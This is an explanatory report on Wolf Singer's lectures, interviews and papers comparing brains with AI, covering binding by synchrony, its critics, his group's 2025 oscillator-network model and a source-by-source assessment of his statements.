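# Wolf Singer's public lectures and interviews on brains, AI and society

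## Who Wolf Singer is and where he has spoken about AI

Wolf Singer is a German neurophysiologist who studies how nerve cells and their circuits work. Since at least 2016 he has also spoken and written publicly about artificial intelligence in lectures, interviews, podcasts and essays, most of them in German and for a general audience. His position has been fairly constant. He argues that brains and current AI systems solve some of the same problems in different ways, and he doubts that the machines deserve to be called intelligent.

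Singer studied medicine in Munich and Paris and then went into neurophysiology. He directed the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt for about three decades, until 2011, and is now its emeritus director. The Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS) gives his start date as 1981 in *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. mult. Wolf Singer*, while Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, which announced a public lecture by him in 2025, gives 1982. He was also founding director of two other Frankfurt institutes. One is FIAS, which dates from 2004 and works on the theory of nervous systems, among other subjects. The other is the Ernst Strüngmann Institute (ESI), which he set up in 2008 in cooperation with the Max Planck Society. ESI does research on higher brain functions, and he still leads a group there.

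Singer became known for his research on synchrony, the firing of separate neurons at the same moment. Different parts of the brain respond to an object's colour, shape and movement, yet a person sees one thing. Singer's theory is that the neurons responding to these features fire in step, and that this shared timing joins their signals into a single perception. His interest in AI follows from this theory. If the brain uses timing to compute, a machine that doesn't use timing in this way computes differently, however good its answers are.

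### Neurons, synapses and networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires, which means it sends a short electrical pulse down its fibre. A synapse is the contact point where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses vary in strength, and their strength changes with experience, which is a large part of learning. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together.

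An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a very simplified version of this scheme. Its units are numbers rather than cells. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which corresponds to a synapse, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the sum reaches a threshold. For example, a unit might have two inputs, A and B, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5. If only A is present, the sum is 1 and the unit does not respond. If both are present, the sum is 2 and it does. The unit therefore detects a combination, as a conjunction-specific neuron does in a brain. If the threshold were 0.5, the unit would respond to either input alone, so a network's behavior depends on its weights and thresholds. Engineers rarely set these by hand. They usually train the network with backpropagation, which compares its output with the desired one and sends the error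 backwards to adjust each connection.

In a feed-forward network, signals pass in one direction, from the input through successive layers to the output. A network for recognising pictures might respond to edges in an early layer, to corners and curves in later ones, and to whole objects near the end. "Deep" learning means that the network has many layers. Early networks had three layers and a few dozen units, but by about 2020 large ones had more than a hundred layers and millions of units.

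In a recurrent network, units also send signals back to one another, so activity can circulate after the input has gone. If two units pass a signal back and forth and each pass multiplies it by 0.9, about a third of the signal is left after ten passes. This fading memory of recent input lets the network distinguish "A, then B" from "B, then A". But if each pass multiplies the signal by 1.1, it more than doubles after ten passes and keeps growing. Recurrent networks are harder to control than feed-forward ones because their activity can die out or escalate, as it does in an epileptic seizure.

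Brains use both feed-forward and recurrent connections. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, recurrent connections far outnumber feed-forward ones, and Singer bases much of his case against equating brains with AI on this fact. But the difference is one of degree, since engineers have built recurrent networks for decades. A large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is hard to classify because signals run one way through its layers within a single step, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

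### How well each statement is documented

Singer's own writing is the best evidence of what he thinks, and his main piece on AI is the chapter "Differences Between Natural and Artificial Cognitive Systems". It opens the part on foundations in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues (2021). The book grew out of a conference that two Vatican bodies, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, held on 16 and 17 May 2019. Singer has belonged to the first of these since 1992. It is unclear whether he gave the chapter as a talk there, because von Braun and colleagues thank the participants as a group in their acknowledgements without naming the speakers.

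Singer had worked on AI with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences before. He signed its *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Facebook's then head of AI research Yann LeCun, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others. The signatories judged that AI "remains far from human" and saw no sign of an imminent runaway intelligence with a will of its own. They also suggested that software might one day have to pass ethical and safety tests before release, as cars pass crash tests. Twenty people signed the statement, so it shows what Singer was willing to endorse but is not a guide to how he would put things himself.

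Recordings preserve Singer's own words, but unrevised, and the interviewer chooses the topics. Boucsein (2022) published a video conversation together with his list of questions in *Interview mit Prof. Dr. Wolf Singer „Kann das Gehirn das Gehirn verstehen?“*. Most of the questions concern consciousness and free will, but one is about whether feedback circuits like the brain's could be rebuilt in silicon to produce "strong AI", roughly a machine with a mind in the full sense. Singer and his ESI colleague Felix Effenberger also appeared on the podcast of SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. The host, Thomas Ramge, asked them whether the brain calculates in waves and why the housefly is cleverer than people think. In 2025, Singer and Effenberger published a paper with two co-authors on what oscillations do in the circuits of the cortex, so the podcast was partly an account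 of recent research for a general audience.

Newspaper and magazine pieces are slightly weaker sources, since a journalist selects the answers and an editor usually writes the headline. ESI's *Wolf Singer* lists these pieces by date. In the headline of one, a *Wiener Zeitung* interview of 14 February 2020, computers are "himmelweit weg" (worlds away) from intelligence. The interview probably came out of Singer's visit to Vienna three days earlier, when he gave a talk at the Institute of Molecular Biotechnology (IMBA). The host's report, IMBA's *„Wunderwerk Gehirn“ mit Wolf Singer und Nina Corsini* (2020), does not discuss AI, but it quotes him directly. He told the audience that the brain organises itself without a conductor. He also asked them to picture three pendulums. Each one's swing is easy to describe, but when they are joined with a rubber band, their motion becomes nearly chaotic.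 He compared the brain to millions of these pendulums.

Other appearances form similar pairs. ESI lists an article in the Humanistischer Pressedienst (hpd), a humanist news service, for 13 November 2020. The programme in Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Wo sitzt der Geist?* (2020) shows that Singer was due to speak on natural and artificial intelligence at an online symposium the next day. A July 2025 piece on the science site Spektrum.de has almost the same title as the Weimar announcement from May. The number of appearances therefore overstates the number of separate arguments. Singer seems to present the same few ideas about AI repeatedly, which is normal for a public lecturer.

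Announcements are the weakest evidence because organisers write them before anyone has spoken. Universität Tübingen's *CIN Dialogues* (2019) is a press release for Singer's debate with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former minister of state for culture. It gives the topic, whether machine-learning systems can be moral agents, but not Singer's answer.

According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's announcement, Singer holds that artificial systems process digital signals one after another in strict hierarchies, while brains process analogue signals all at once in densely connected networks with a flat hierarchy. The summary is useful, but at least one sentence overstates his view by saying that artificial systems "are not dynamic". In his own chapter, Singer discusses artificial recurrent networks that compute through their changing activity, and he objects that they capture only a few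 features of biological ones.

It is unclear whether Singer's planned dialogue with the Heidelberg neurobiologist Hannah Monyer took place. *Wolf Singer and Hannah Monyer*, a notice from the cultural centre DAI Heidelberg, announces the event and then its postponement because of the pandemic. DAI Heidelberg later advertised it again under the same title. Neither notice is dated or confirms that the two met on stage. The later one attributes to Singer the line "A housefly outshines any robot!" This quotation is better supported than the rest of the notice, because the Max Planck Society lists a 2020 piece in the online magazine *Merton* with the same words as its German title.

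The table lists the statements in order. If the content of a statement is known only from a title or an announcement, the second-to-last column gives the topic instead of a thesis.

| Date | Occasion and audience | Form | Thesis or topic | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 Nov–1 Dec 2016 | Vatican workshop on the power and limits of AI; scientists | Full text, joint statement | AI is still far from human intelligence | Pontifical Academy of Sciences |
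| 25 Nov 2019 | Dialogue with Julian Nida-Rümelin, Tübingen; general public | Announcement | Topic: can a machine be a moral agent? | Universität Tübingen |
| 14 Feb 2020 | *Wiener Zeitung*; newspaper readers | Press interview | Computers are worlds away from intelligence | ESI |
| 2020 | *Merton*; online readers | Magazine piece | A housefly puts any robot in the shade | Max Planck Society |
| 13 Nov 2020 | hpd; online readers | Press article | Topic: how intelligent is AI? | ESI |
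| 14 Nov 2020 | Kortizes symposium; online audience | Announcement | Topic: how technical and biological systems differ | Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung |
| 2021 | Chapter in *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*; academic readers | Full text, by Singer | AI makes little use of the recurrent dynamics on which brains rely | von Braun and colleagues |
| 17 Sep 2021 | Hertie Foundation podcast; general public | Audio | Topic: "the democratic brain" | ESI |
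| 22 Mar 2022 | Zoomposium interview; online audience | Video | Topic: can the brain understand the brain? | Boucsein |
| 8 Mar 2023 | *Die Zeit*; newspaper readers | Press article | Topic: oscillation "in our heads" | ESI |
| 5 May 2025 | SPRIND podcast with Felix Effenberger; general public | Audio | Topic: does the brain calculate in waves, and what can AI learn from it? | SPRIND |
| 27 May 2025 | Lecture in Weimar; general public | Announcement | Brains and AI work on fundamentally different principles | Bauhaus-Universität Weimar |
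| 9 Jul 2025 | Spektrum.de; online readers | Online piece | Topic: do brains and computers share the same principles? | ESI |
| Unknown | Dialogue with Hannah Monyer, Heidelberg; general public | Two announcements | AI cannot develop new ideas | DAI Heidelberg |

### From Go programs to language models

The AI systems in these comparisons changed over the years. Singer's 2021 chapter uses examples that impressed people in the late 2010s: programs that beat professional players at Go and chess, self-driving cars, and networks that classify images. The Weimar announcement of May 2025, which came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, listed large language models alongside image recognition and board games, with ChatGPT as the example. The university may have chosen that example, so it is weak evidence of how much Singer himself had come to talk about language models.

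Singer drew much the same contrast in 2021 and 2025, between layered machines and densely interconnected, oscillating brains. He may have found a difference fundamental enough to hold even as the technology changed. He may also have applied to language models some conclusions he first reached about Go programs, which would need to be tested again.

The latest entry on ESI's list about how brains compare with computers is the Spektrum.de piece of 9 July 2025. The only newer entry is a broadcaster's item on optical illusions from 21 July. All of Singer's statements with a known date are therefore older than the AI systems of 2026.

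## Distributed and centralized processing in brains and machines

Singer's most repeated claim about the brain is that it has no centre. No single place receives all the information, and no inner observer looks at the result and decides what to do. He presented this idea to physicists at CERN in a 2008 colloquium, *The brain, an orchestra without conductor*, and was still using the image of the missing conductor in Vienna in 2020. The title of the 2021 podcast on ESI's list, "Das demokratische Gehirn" (the democratic brain), seems to express the same idea in political terms, though the producers may have chosen it.

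When Singer compares brains with computers, he tends to combine this claim with two others, that brains have a flat hierarchy and that they work in parallel. The three claims are separate, and some are more accurate than others when the comparison is with current AI.

### No centre and no observer

Singer (2009), in *The Brain, a Complex Self-organizing System*, starts from an intuition that he thinks most people share. Everything a person sees, hears and remembers seems to come together at one place in the brain, where the self sits and makes decisions. René Descartes looked for this place in the brains of cows. He settled on the pineal organ because, unlike most brain structures, it is not paired. (Biologists now know that it helps regulate the body's daily rhythm.) Descartes looked for a location even though his theory didn't need one, since he thought mind and matter were entirely separate.

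Anatomists have found no such spot, only a large number of cortical areas, most of them linked in both directions. Singer's example is a person who strokes a barking dog and judges it to be friendly. Visual areas respond to the dog's shape, touch areas to its fur and auditory areas to the barking, while the limbic system adds the emotional tone. No single area represents the complete dog. On Singer's account, the perception of the dog is the whole pattern of activity across these areas.

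The brain's links resemble a small-world network, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep the route between any two points short. Airline routes work this way. *Neuroscience explores our internal universe* (CERN Courier, 2008) gives round figures of up to 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or about 1,000 connections per neuron. Each neuron therefore has a direct link to only about one in every hundred million others, so the brain needs some way of keeping indirect routes short.

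Singer's slides for a public lecture in Paderborn, *Wer regiert im Gehirn?* (2012) ("Who governs in the brain?"), outline how a decision comes about if nobody makes it. A decision forms in the same way as a perception, with activity settling into the pattern that is most stable and has the fewest internal contradictions, given the brain's history and the present situation. If two outcomes are equally likely, which Singer considers rare, random fluctuations determine which one occurs. Evaluation systems then detect that the activity has become stable and end the search. These systems respond only to how coherent the overall state is, not to what the decision is about.

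Because of these evaluation systems, the brain's lack of a centre is a matter of degree. Singer says that these systems are distributed too, but he also describes a few specialised centres deep in the brain that send a signal to the whole forebrain when something is worth learning. Evidence also converges in particular places. In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe neurons in the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the head, that respond when a monkey is about to look at a certain target. The strength of their response depends on how good the evidence for that choice is. The brain therefore seems to have many local points of convergence, some of them influential. Singer's claim that the brain has no centre is plausible if it means, as he usually puts it, that no single point does everything.

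### Control, hierarchy and parallel processing in machines

A conventional computer program fits the machine half of Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's summary quite well. A neural network fits it only in part.

Central control is the weakest of the contrasts. A large language model has no unit that monitors the others and chooses the next word. Each layer holds thousands of numbers, and a concept is usually a pattern across many of them. The last step does combine everything, because the model has to produce one word at a time, but people also speak one word at a time. Brains and artificial networks both lack the kind of centre Descartes looked for, so this feature can't explain why one should count as intelligent and the other not.

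The contrast in hierarchy is more accurate, but both systems are hierarchies, and they differ mainly in feedback. Within a single step, a language model has no counterpart to the backward connections of the cortex. "Flat" is too strong a word for the cortex, since Singer himself describes visual areas arranged in levels, much like the layers of an image-recognition network. Artificial networks aren't strictly hierarchical either, because engineers add connections that skip layers.

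Brains and AI systems both combine serial and parallel processing. The chips that run AI carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and a language model processes all the words of a question together. Its layers run in series, though, because each needs the output of the one before it, and the model produces its answer one word at a time. Brains have serial stages too. Signals take time to pass through successive visual areas, and the eyes jump to a new point about four times a second.

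Singer also argues, more narrowly and I think more convincingly, that neurons in a recurrent network influence one another continuously and simultaneously, whereas a digital computer has to calculate this mutual influence in small steps. This makes digital computers slow and inefficient at imitating a brain, but it leaves open whether they can do what a brain does by other means.

### Two ways to encode a combination

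Singer's more technical argument is about how a network represents features that go together, such as a colour and a shape. A network can have a conjunction-specific neuron for every combination, or it can have a neuron for every feature and represent each object by an assembly of these neurons. Singer thinks that evolution has combined the two methods.

Suppose a simple world contains objects in four colours, four shapes and 100 positions. A network with conjunction-specific units needs 4 × 4 × 100 = 1,600 of them, one for each possible object. A network with feature units needs 4 + 4 + 100 = 108, and a red square at position 12 activates the units for "red", "square" and "position 12". If the objects can also have any of ten textures, the number of conjunction-specific units rises to 16,000 and the number of feature units to 118. Singer calls the rapid growth in conjunction-specific units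 the combinatorial explosion. He compares assemblies to the alphabet, whose 26 letters are enough to write the world's literature.

Conjunction-specific neurons are fast, and their activity is unambiguous. Singer thinks the brain uses them for things that are very familiar or especially important to behaviour. The brain can't rely on them alone because people recognise objects they have never seen before, and it can't keep a neuron in reserve for each of those objects.

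### The binding problem

Assemblies save neurons but create the binding problem. A red square next to a blue circle activates the units for red, blue, square and circle, and so does a red circle next to a blue square. If a neuron can only signal that its feature is present, by firing faster, the rest of the brain can't tell the two scenes apart.

The physicist Christoph von der Malsburg proposed a solution in 1981. A neuron's firing rate would still show that its feature is present, while the timing of its pulses would show which other neurons it belongs with. Singer's group later linked this idea to rhythmic activity in the visual cortex at about 40 cycles a second. Each cycle lasts about 25 milliseconds, so the neurons for one object could fire early in the cycle and those for the other could fire late. The times in the table are made up for illustration.

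| Unit | Fires at, for a red square and a blue circle | Fires at, for a red circle and a blue square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Blue | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Square | 5 ms | 17 ms |
| Circle | 17 ms | 5 ms |

Every unit fires once per cycle in both scenes, so the firing rates are identical. But "square" fires together with "red" in one scene and with "blue" in the other.

Singer's laboratory came across synchronized firing in the mid-1980s, while studying how experience shapes the developing visual cortex. The best-known report is *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization* (1989), by Gray, König, Engel and Singer. They recorded from small groups of neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. At many sites, the neurons fired in bursts about 25 milliseconds apart.

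The crucial comparison used pairs of sites about 7 millimetres apart that responded to different parts of the visual field. When one long bar moved across both parts, the two groups of neurons fired in close synchrony. Synchrony was weaker when two separate but similar bars crossed those parts, and weakest when the bars moved in opposite directions. This is roughly what von der Malsburg's idea predicts, assuming a cat sees the long bar as one object and the opposing bars as two.

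### Objections to binding by synchrony, and Singer's replies

Shadlen and Movshon think this comparison did more than any other finding to make the theory popular, but they point out that the 1989 paper reports only two cases out of a much larger number of recordings. A long bar also stimulates the neurons between the two sites, which could link activity at the two sites whether or not the brain treats the bar as one object. The cats were under anaesthetic, so nobody could test what they perceived.

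Singer's group answered some of this. In 1996, Kreiter and Singer reported synchronized firing in awake macaque monkeys. The synchrony was again stronger when one bar stimulated both groups of neurons than when two bars did. A year later, Fries and colleagues showed cats with a squint a different image in each eye, a situation in which one eye's image tends to suppress the other's. Synchrony rose among neurons responding to the presumably dominant eye and fell among those responding to the suppressed eye. Shadlen and Movshon find this intriguing but object that the researchers tested the cats' perception and recorded from their neurons in separate experiments.

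Shadlen and Movshon give more weight to a 1998 study in which Lamme and Spekreijse recorded neurons in monkeys that were judging a figure against a background. Neurons responding to the same region were no more synchronized than neurons responding to different regions. That counts against the theory, although they concede that the correlations in this study may have been too broad in time to count as synchrony.

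Laboratories also disagreed about how common the rhythm is. Singer's group and some others found it in about half of their recordings, but most laboratories found it at only 2 to 5 percent of sites. The answer may depend partly on what researchers measure. *Superimposed gratings induce diverse response patterns of gamma oscillations* (2021) reports strong rhythms in the relevant frequency range at 396 of 480 sites in five anaesthetised cats. The rhythms were in the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells near the electrode. The experimenters chose large moving gratings that suited most sites. A strong rhythm in the combined signal doesn't show that individual neurons fire in time with it, so the study doesn't settle the dispute.

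Some objections would apply even if synchrony were everywhere. If two pulses within 5 to 10 milliseconds of each other count as synchronous, a 25-millisecond cycle has room for two to five objects. Shadlen and Movshon consider this too few. I find this limit less damaging than they do, since people can't keep track of many objects at once either.

A more serious worry is whether neurons could detect the signal. Shadlen and Movshon imagine a neuron with ten inputs, each firing ten times a second at random. Four pulses will arrive within 5 milliseconds of one another only about once a second, so such a coincidence would be informative. But a real cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses and receives several hundred excitatory pulses for each one it fires. If it receives 300 for each one and fires ten times a second, about 15 pulses arrive every 5 milliseconds, so a coincidence of four would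 be uninformative. Singer replies that synchronized inputs drive a neuron as effectively as faster firing does. This answers the worry only if the synchronized group is large enough to stand out from the background.

I think the strongest objection is that synchrony could at most label a solution to the binding problem, because something else has to work out which features belong together. Shadlen and Movshon use a picture of overlapping arrows, in which two edges line up and share a colour but belong to different arrows. A neuron early in the visual system responds to only a tiny patch, so grouping by alignment and colour at that stage would join the wrong edges. They also note that people with damage to both sides of the parietal region may perceive only parts of a scene at a time. Damage to early visual areas does not obviously cause this problem. This suggests that the brain solves binding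 at a late stage, which makes it unclear why early neurons should carry the label.

Singer's best answer is that the connections between neurons group the features. Through Hebbian learning, neurons for features that often occur together become strongly linked, and linked neurons synchronize more easily. Synchrony would then be the result of a calculation the network performs through its wiring. This could work for simple regularities, such as the tendency of aligned edges to belong to the same object. It is less clear how the connections could group the arrows correctly, where that regularity is misleading, without input from higher areas.

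Singer has also widened the theory. By 2009 he was proposing that synchrony helps with attention, short-term memory, the routing of signals between areas and access to consciousness, and in his 2012 slides he presents evidence that it is weaker in people with schizophrenia. Some of this may well be right, but synchrony could matter for attention without solving the binding problem, so these findings don't support the original claim. He is right that for a long time researchers recorded from one neuron at a time, which can't reveal synchrony. In the slides he still calls synchrony a "probable mechanism" for binding, though "possible" would be closer to the evidence.

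### Does the combinatorial explosion affect current AI?

Singer also applies the combinatorial explosion to AI, arguing that a feed-forward network that relied entirely on conjunction-specific units would need an astronomical number of them to cope with the real world. The arithmetic is correct, but current models represent things as patterns across shared units rather than reserving a unit for each combination, so they need far fewer units. Eleven units that are each on or off can form 2,048 patterns, more than enough for the 1,600 objects in the example above. Artificial networks therefore already have much of the efficiency that Singer attributes to assemblies.

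Shared units bring back the binding problem, which language models handle with a mechanism called attention. The model keeps a separate list of numbers for each word and uses attention to pass information between the lists. When it processes "circle" in the phrase "a red square and a blue circle", it scores how relevant each earlier word is. The model turns these scores into weights with the exponential function. If "blue" scores 4, "red" scores 1 and the other words are ignored, "blue" gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95 percent, and "red" gets 5 percent. The list for "circle" then takes in mostly information from "blue". If the phrase is "a blue square and a red circle", the weights are reversed. The grouping is temporary and depends on the input, as in an assembly, but it doesn't depend on the timing of firing.

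Many image models do something similar with small patches of a picture in place of words. A feature's location then helps show what it belongs to. Shadlen and Movshon suggest that the brain can use location too, because the visual cortex is laid out like a map. In the simple world above, 400 units for colours at particular positions and 400 for shapes at particular positions would distinguish the red square from the blue circle without synchrony. They think it is harder to group the parts of an object that extends over many positions.

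Attention itself takes a lot of computation, but the amount grows much more slowly than in a combinatorial explosion. A model that compares each word with itself and every earlier word makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 words and about 2 million for a text of 2,000. Attention also weakens another of Singer's objections, that purely feed-forward networks have trouble relating events at different times because they lack memory. A language model can relate a word to one thousands of words earlier, as long as both fit into the text it can process at once.

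None of this guarantees correct binding. Image generators in the early 2020s often gave one object the colour the user had requested for another. Developers reduced these errors in later generators without adding synchronized oscillations.

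## Oscillating networks and brain-inspired computing

In his 2025 talks and papers, Singer adds a proposal to his criticism of AI. He thinks the cortex computes with waves of activity, and that machines built on the same principle could use much less energy. The proposal is based mainly on a computer model that his group published in January 2025.

### Ripples in a pond

Singer explains the idea with a pond. He used the image in his 2021 chapter, and *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks* (Singer and Effenberger, 2025) develops it further. Someone throws several stones into the water at different places and times. Each stone sends out a ring of ripples, and a bigger stone makes higher ones. Where two rings meet, they interfere, which means their heights add up. Two crests make a higher crest, while a crest and a trough of the same size cancel out. The rings then pass through each other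 and carry on. Sensors at several points could record the height, frequency and timing of the ripples. As long as the ripples last, an observer could usually work out from these records where and when each stone fell.

Suppose the ripples travel half a metre per second and lose half their height every five seconds. One stone falls, and another of the same size follows ten seconds later. Five seconds after that, the newer ring has a radius of 2.5 metres and half its original height. The older ring has a radius of 7.5 metres and an eighth of its original height. The water holds traces of both events and their order, and the older trace is weaker. Recurrent networks have the same fading memory.

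A falling stone takes about four numbers to describe: two for its place, one for the time and one for its size. The water takes many more; fifty sensors that each record three quantities produce 150 at every moment. A state that takes this many numbers to describe is called high-dimensional.

Extra dimensions can make patterns easier to separate. If one group of inputs has the values −1 and 1 and another has the value 0, no single cut-off divides them. Adding each input's square as a second dimension gives the first group a 1 and the second a 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the squares separates them. A recurrent network whose units respond nonlinearly produces many such dimensions, and a simple classifier can learn which ones are useful. Engineers call this reservoir computing. In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a tank of water as the reservoir, and its waves helped a very simple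 network tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart.

Unlike a pond, the cortex has long fibres that connect distant neurons directly, and experience changes its connections. Singer thinks this lets the cortex compare each incoming pattern with its priors while the waves interact. A pond also needs an observer to interpret its ripples. Singer and Effenberger argue that the cortex doesn't, because each area's pattern is the input to the next area, all the way to the muscles. Their argument is plausible, but the pond analogy doesn't illustrate it.

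### A network of damped oscillators

It is hard to test in an animal whether oscillations help the brain compute, because suppressing them also changes much else. Singer and three co-authors therefore simulated a network in which they could control the oscillations (Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025, *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*). They call the model a harmonic oscillator recurrent network, or HORN.

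Each unit stands for a small circuit of neurons and behaves like a weight on a spring. A push sets it swinging, and friction gradually stops it. The equation is:

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = α · tanh(input)

Here x is the unit's activity, which corresponds to the position of the weight, x′ is the speed at which x changes, and x″ is its acceleration. The natural frequency ω sets how fast the unit swings when left alone, the damping γ sets how quickly the swing dies away, and the excitability α sets how strongly the unit responds to input. The tanh function maps the input into the range from −1 to 1. The input combines the outside signal with weighted signals from the network's units, mainly their speeds x′.

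With ω = 0.22 and γ = 0.01 per time step, for example, a unit completes a swing in about 29 steps and loses about a quarter of its height with each swing. If γ is larger than ω, the unit sinks back to rest without swinging. The researchers could therefore turn oscillators into non-oscillators by changing one number, which made the comparison unusually clean. The networks performed worse with the non-oscillators.

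The main task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network received one pixel at a time, row by row, and classified the digit after receiving all 784. In a harder version, the researchers shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image. They also tested the network on recognizing spoken digits and predicting a chaotic mathematical series.

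The researchers compared HORNs with four other recurrent networks. One was plain, and another used leaky integrators, units that add up their input and gradually lose it. The other two, LSTM and GRU, have gates that control what the network keeps. To make the comparison fair, they matched the networks by number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Network | Units at about 2,500 parameters | Units at about 10,000 parameters |
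| --- | --- | --- |
| HORN, plain and leaky | 43 | 94 |
| GRU | 25 | 54 |
| LSTM | 22 | 47 |

HORNs learned faster and reached higher accuracy for their size, especially in small networks. The size of the advantage is hard to state because Effenberger and colleagues report most accuracies as curves. Singer and Effenberger write that HORNs were sometimes better "by orders of magnitude", but in the original paper Effenberger and colleagues use the more cautious "by a large margin" and add that leaky integrators sometimes also did well after tuning.

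The researchers also added random noise to every pixel. In one test, the noise was typically as large as the whole range from black to white. HORN accuracy declined only gradually as noise increased, unlike that of the other networks. Much of this robustness probably comes from the oscillators, which respond most to signals near their own frequency and weaken fast fluctuations.

HORNs succeed on ordinary digits partly because the task has a regular rhythm. A vertical line produces a bright pixel every 28 steps, once per row, and the best natural frequency was about one swing per 28 steps. The units resonate with the line, as a playground swing does with well-timed pushes. Shuffling the pixels destroys this rhythm, so the shuffled task is a better test. HORNs still tolerated noise on the shuffled task, and networks whose units had different frequencies learned faster than uniform ones. Varied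 delays between units also helped, as did a second layer that oscillated more slowly than the first. Rhythms in the cortex also tend to slow from lower to higher areas.

Like the pond, the model also has a fading memory. After the network received two stimuli in succession, a simple classifier could identify both from the same stretch of its activity.

### From small benchmarks to brains and large AI systems

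The model shows that oscillations can help a network compute, but not that the cortex uses them this way. Effenberger and colleagues conclude that brains are "likely" to use them this way. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute's press release, *Researchers discover novel computational principle based on oscillatory brain dynamics* (2025), goes further and announces "compelling evidence" about the brain itself.

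Some similarities between the model and the cortex, such as the oscillations, are weak evidence for Singer's hypothesis because the researchers built them in. Others emerged without being designed. For example, in a version of the model with spontaneous activity, the activity became less variable when a stimulus arrived, as it does in the cortex. This makes his hypothesis somewhat more plausible, although other kinds of network might show the same effect.

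Singer also overstates what the work shows about binding. The Max Planck Society's *The brain calculates with waves* quotes him as saying that the computational strategy provides a mechanism for solving the binding problem and confirms that synchrony can solve it. But the main benchmark presents one digit at a time, so the network never has to determine which features belong to which of several objects. Training also reduced synchrony across the whole network and replaced it with finer patterns that differed from digit to digit.

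The results are even weaker evidence about large AI systems. The larger networks in the table have about 10,000 parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. All the competitors were recurrent networks rather than transformers, the type used in today's language models. The advantage was also greatest at small sizes, so it might shrink or disappear at large ones.

MNIST is much easier when a network sees the whole picture at once, and feed-forward networks already recognised more than 99 percent of its digits in the late 1990s. Effenberger and colleagues also showed whole pictures to a HORN of 196 units, each of which received a patch of 2 by 2 pixels for a single time step. The best accuracy was 90.21 percent. They designed the experiment to study how connections organise themselves rather than to maximise accuracy, but the result gives no reason to expect oscillators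 to replace existing image-recognition networks.

A very large HORN would probably be slow to train on digital chips, because a recurrent network must finish one step before starting the next, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text together. Singer and Effenberger acknowledge that designers avoid temporal dynamics for this reason.

### Backpropagation and Hebbian learning

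In his 2021 chapter, Singer wrongly claims that backpropagation cannot train recurrent networks because it is not sensitive to relations in time. Engineers have long used a version called backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as a separate layer. For the digit task, the computer "unrolls" the network into 784 copies with identical connections, one for each pixel. It then sends the final error backwards through all the copies and adds up the adjustments.

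The method's weakness is that the error signal can die out or escalate over 784 steps, just as activity in a recurrent network can. LSTM, introduced in 1997, was designed to reduce this problem. In an earlier chapter, *Cortical Dynamics*, Singer mentions the argument that unrolling makes the two kinds of network equivalent, and brings up how many layers this would take.

His own group trained the 2025 model with backpropagation through time. Singer and Effenberger now write only that training recurrent networks this way has "remained a challenge", which is much more accurate.

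The 2021 chapter also says that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used LSTM. DeepMind's papers instead describe AlphaGo and its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, as combining feed-forward convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo Zero's network received the last eight board positions as part of its input, so it didn't need a recurrent memory to take recent moves into account. Singer offers AlphaGo as an example of AI borrowing from recurrent networks, but it is better evidence of what feed-forward networks can do when a search program uses them.

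Singer has a stronger point about biology. Backpropagation needs a detailed error signal for every connection, and it is unclear how a brain could deliver one. Hebbian learning needs only the activity of the two neurons each connection joins. Effenberger and colleagues found that backpropagation changed the connections in their model much as a Hebbian rule would predict. This was also true of non-oscillating networks, though less clearly.

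They then replaced backpropagation with a simple rule that changes each connection between two oscillators in proportion to their correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.01, a Hebbian rule adds 0.008 to the connection, and an anti-Hebbian rule subtracts the same amount.

In a network of 64 identical oscillators, the anti-Hebbian rule did about as well as backpropagation. These oscillators start out almost in unison, so weakening the links between them lets them respond in more varied ways. The ordinary Hebbian rule did better than fixed connections in networks with mixed frequencies. Singer and Effenberger blur the difference between the two rules when they credit a "Hebbian rule" with the result in the uniform network. They also conclude that such rules can in principle replace backpropagation, but the input and output connections in these experiments were still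 trained by backpropagation, so the results show that a local rule can do part of the learning.

### The comparison with quantum computers

According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, Singer sees the brain's strategy as similar "in some respects" to a quantum computer's. The similarity is real, but ordinary waves of any kind also have it.

When ripples in the pond overlap, they add up, which is called superposition. Quantum states also combine by addition, and their parts can strengthen or cancel one another. A quantum computer uses this interference to make wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely.

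Ordinary waves lack entanglement, a link between quantum particles that makes it impossible to describe each one separately. Describing fifty oscillators takes 100 numbers, a position and a speed for each, while describing fifty entangled quantum bits can take 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. The largest known advantages of quantum computers depend on entanglement, so a network of oscillators should not be expected to have them. Singer and Effenberger acknowledge that their model cannot reproduce entanglement. The Weimar announcement does not mention this limit, so a listener could easily overestimate how far the comparison goes.

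### Hardware and energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can draw 700 or more. Singer thinks analogue hardware could narrow the gap. A digital computer that simulates an oscillator has to move numbers between memory and processor at every step. In an analogue circuit, a voltage can itself oscillate, and the same circuit stores and changes the state.

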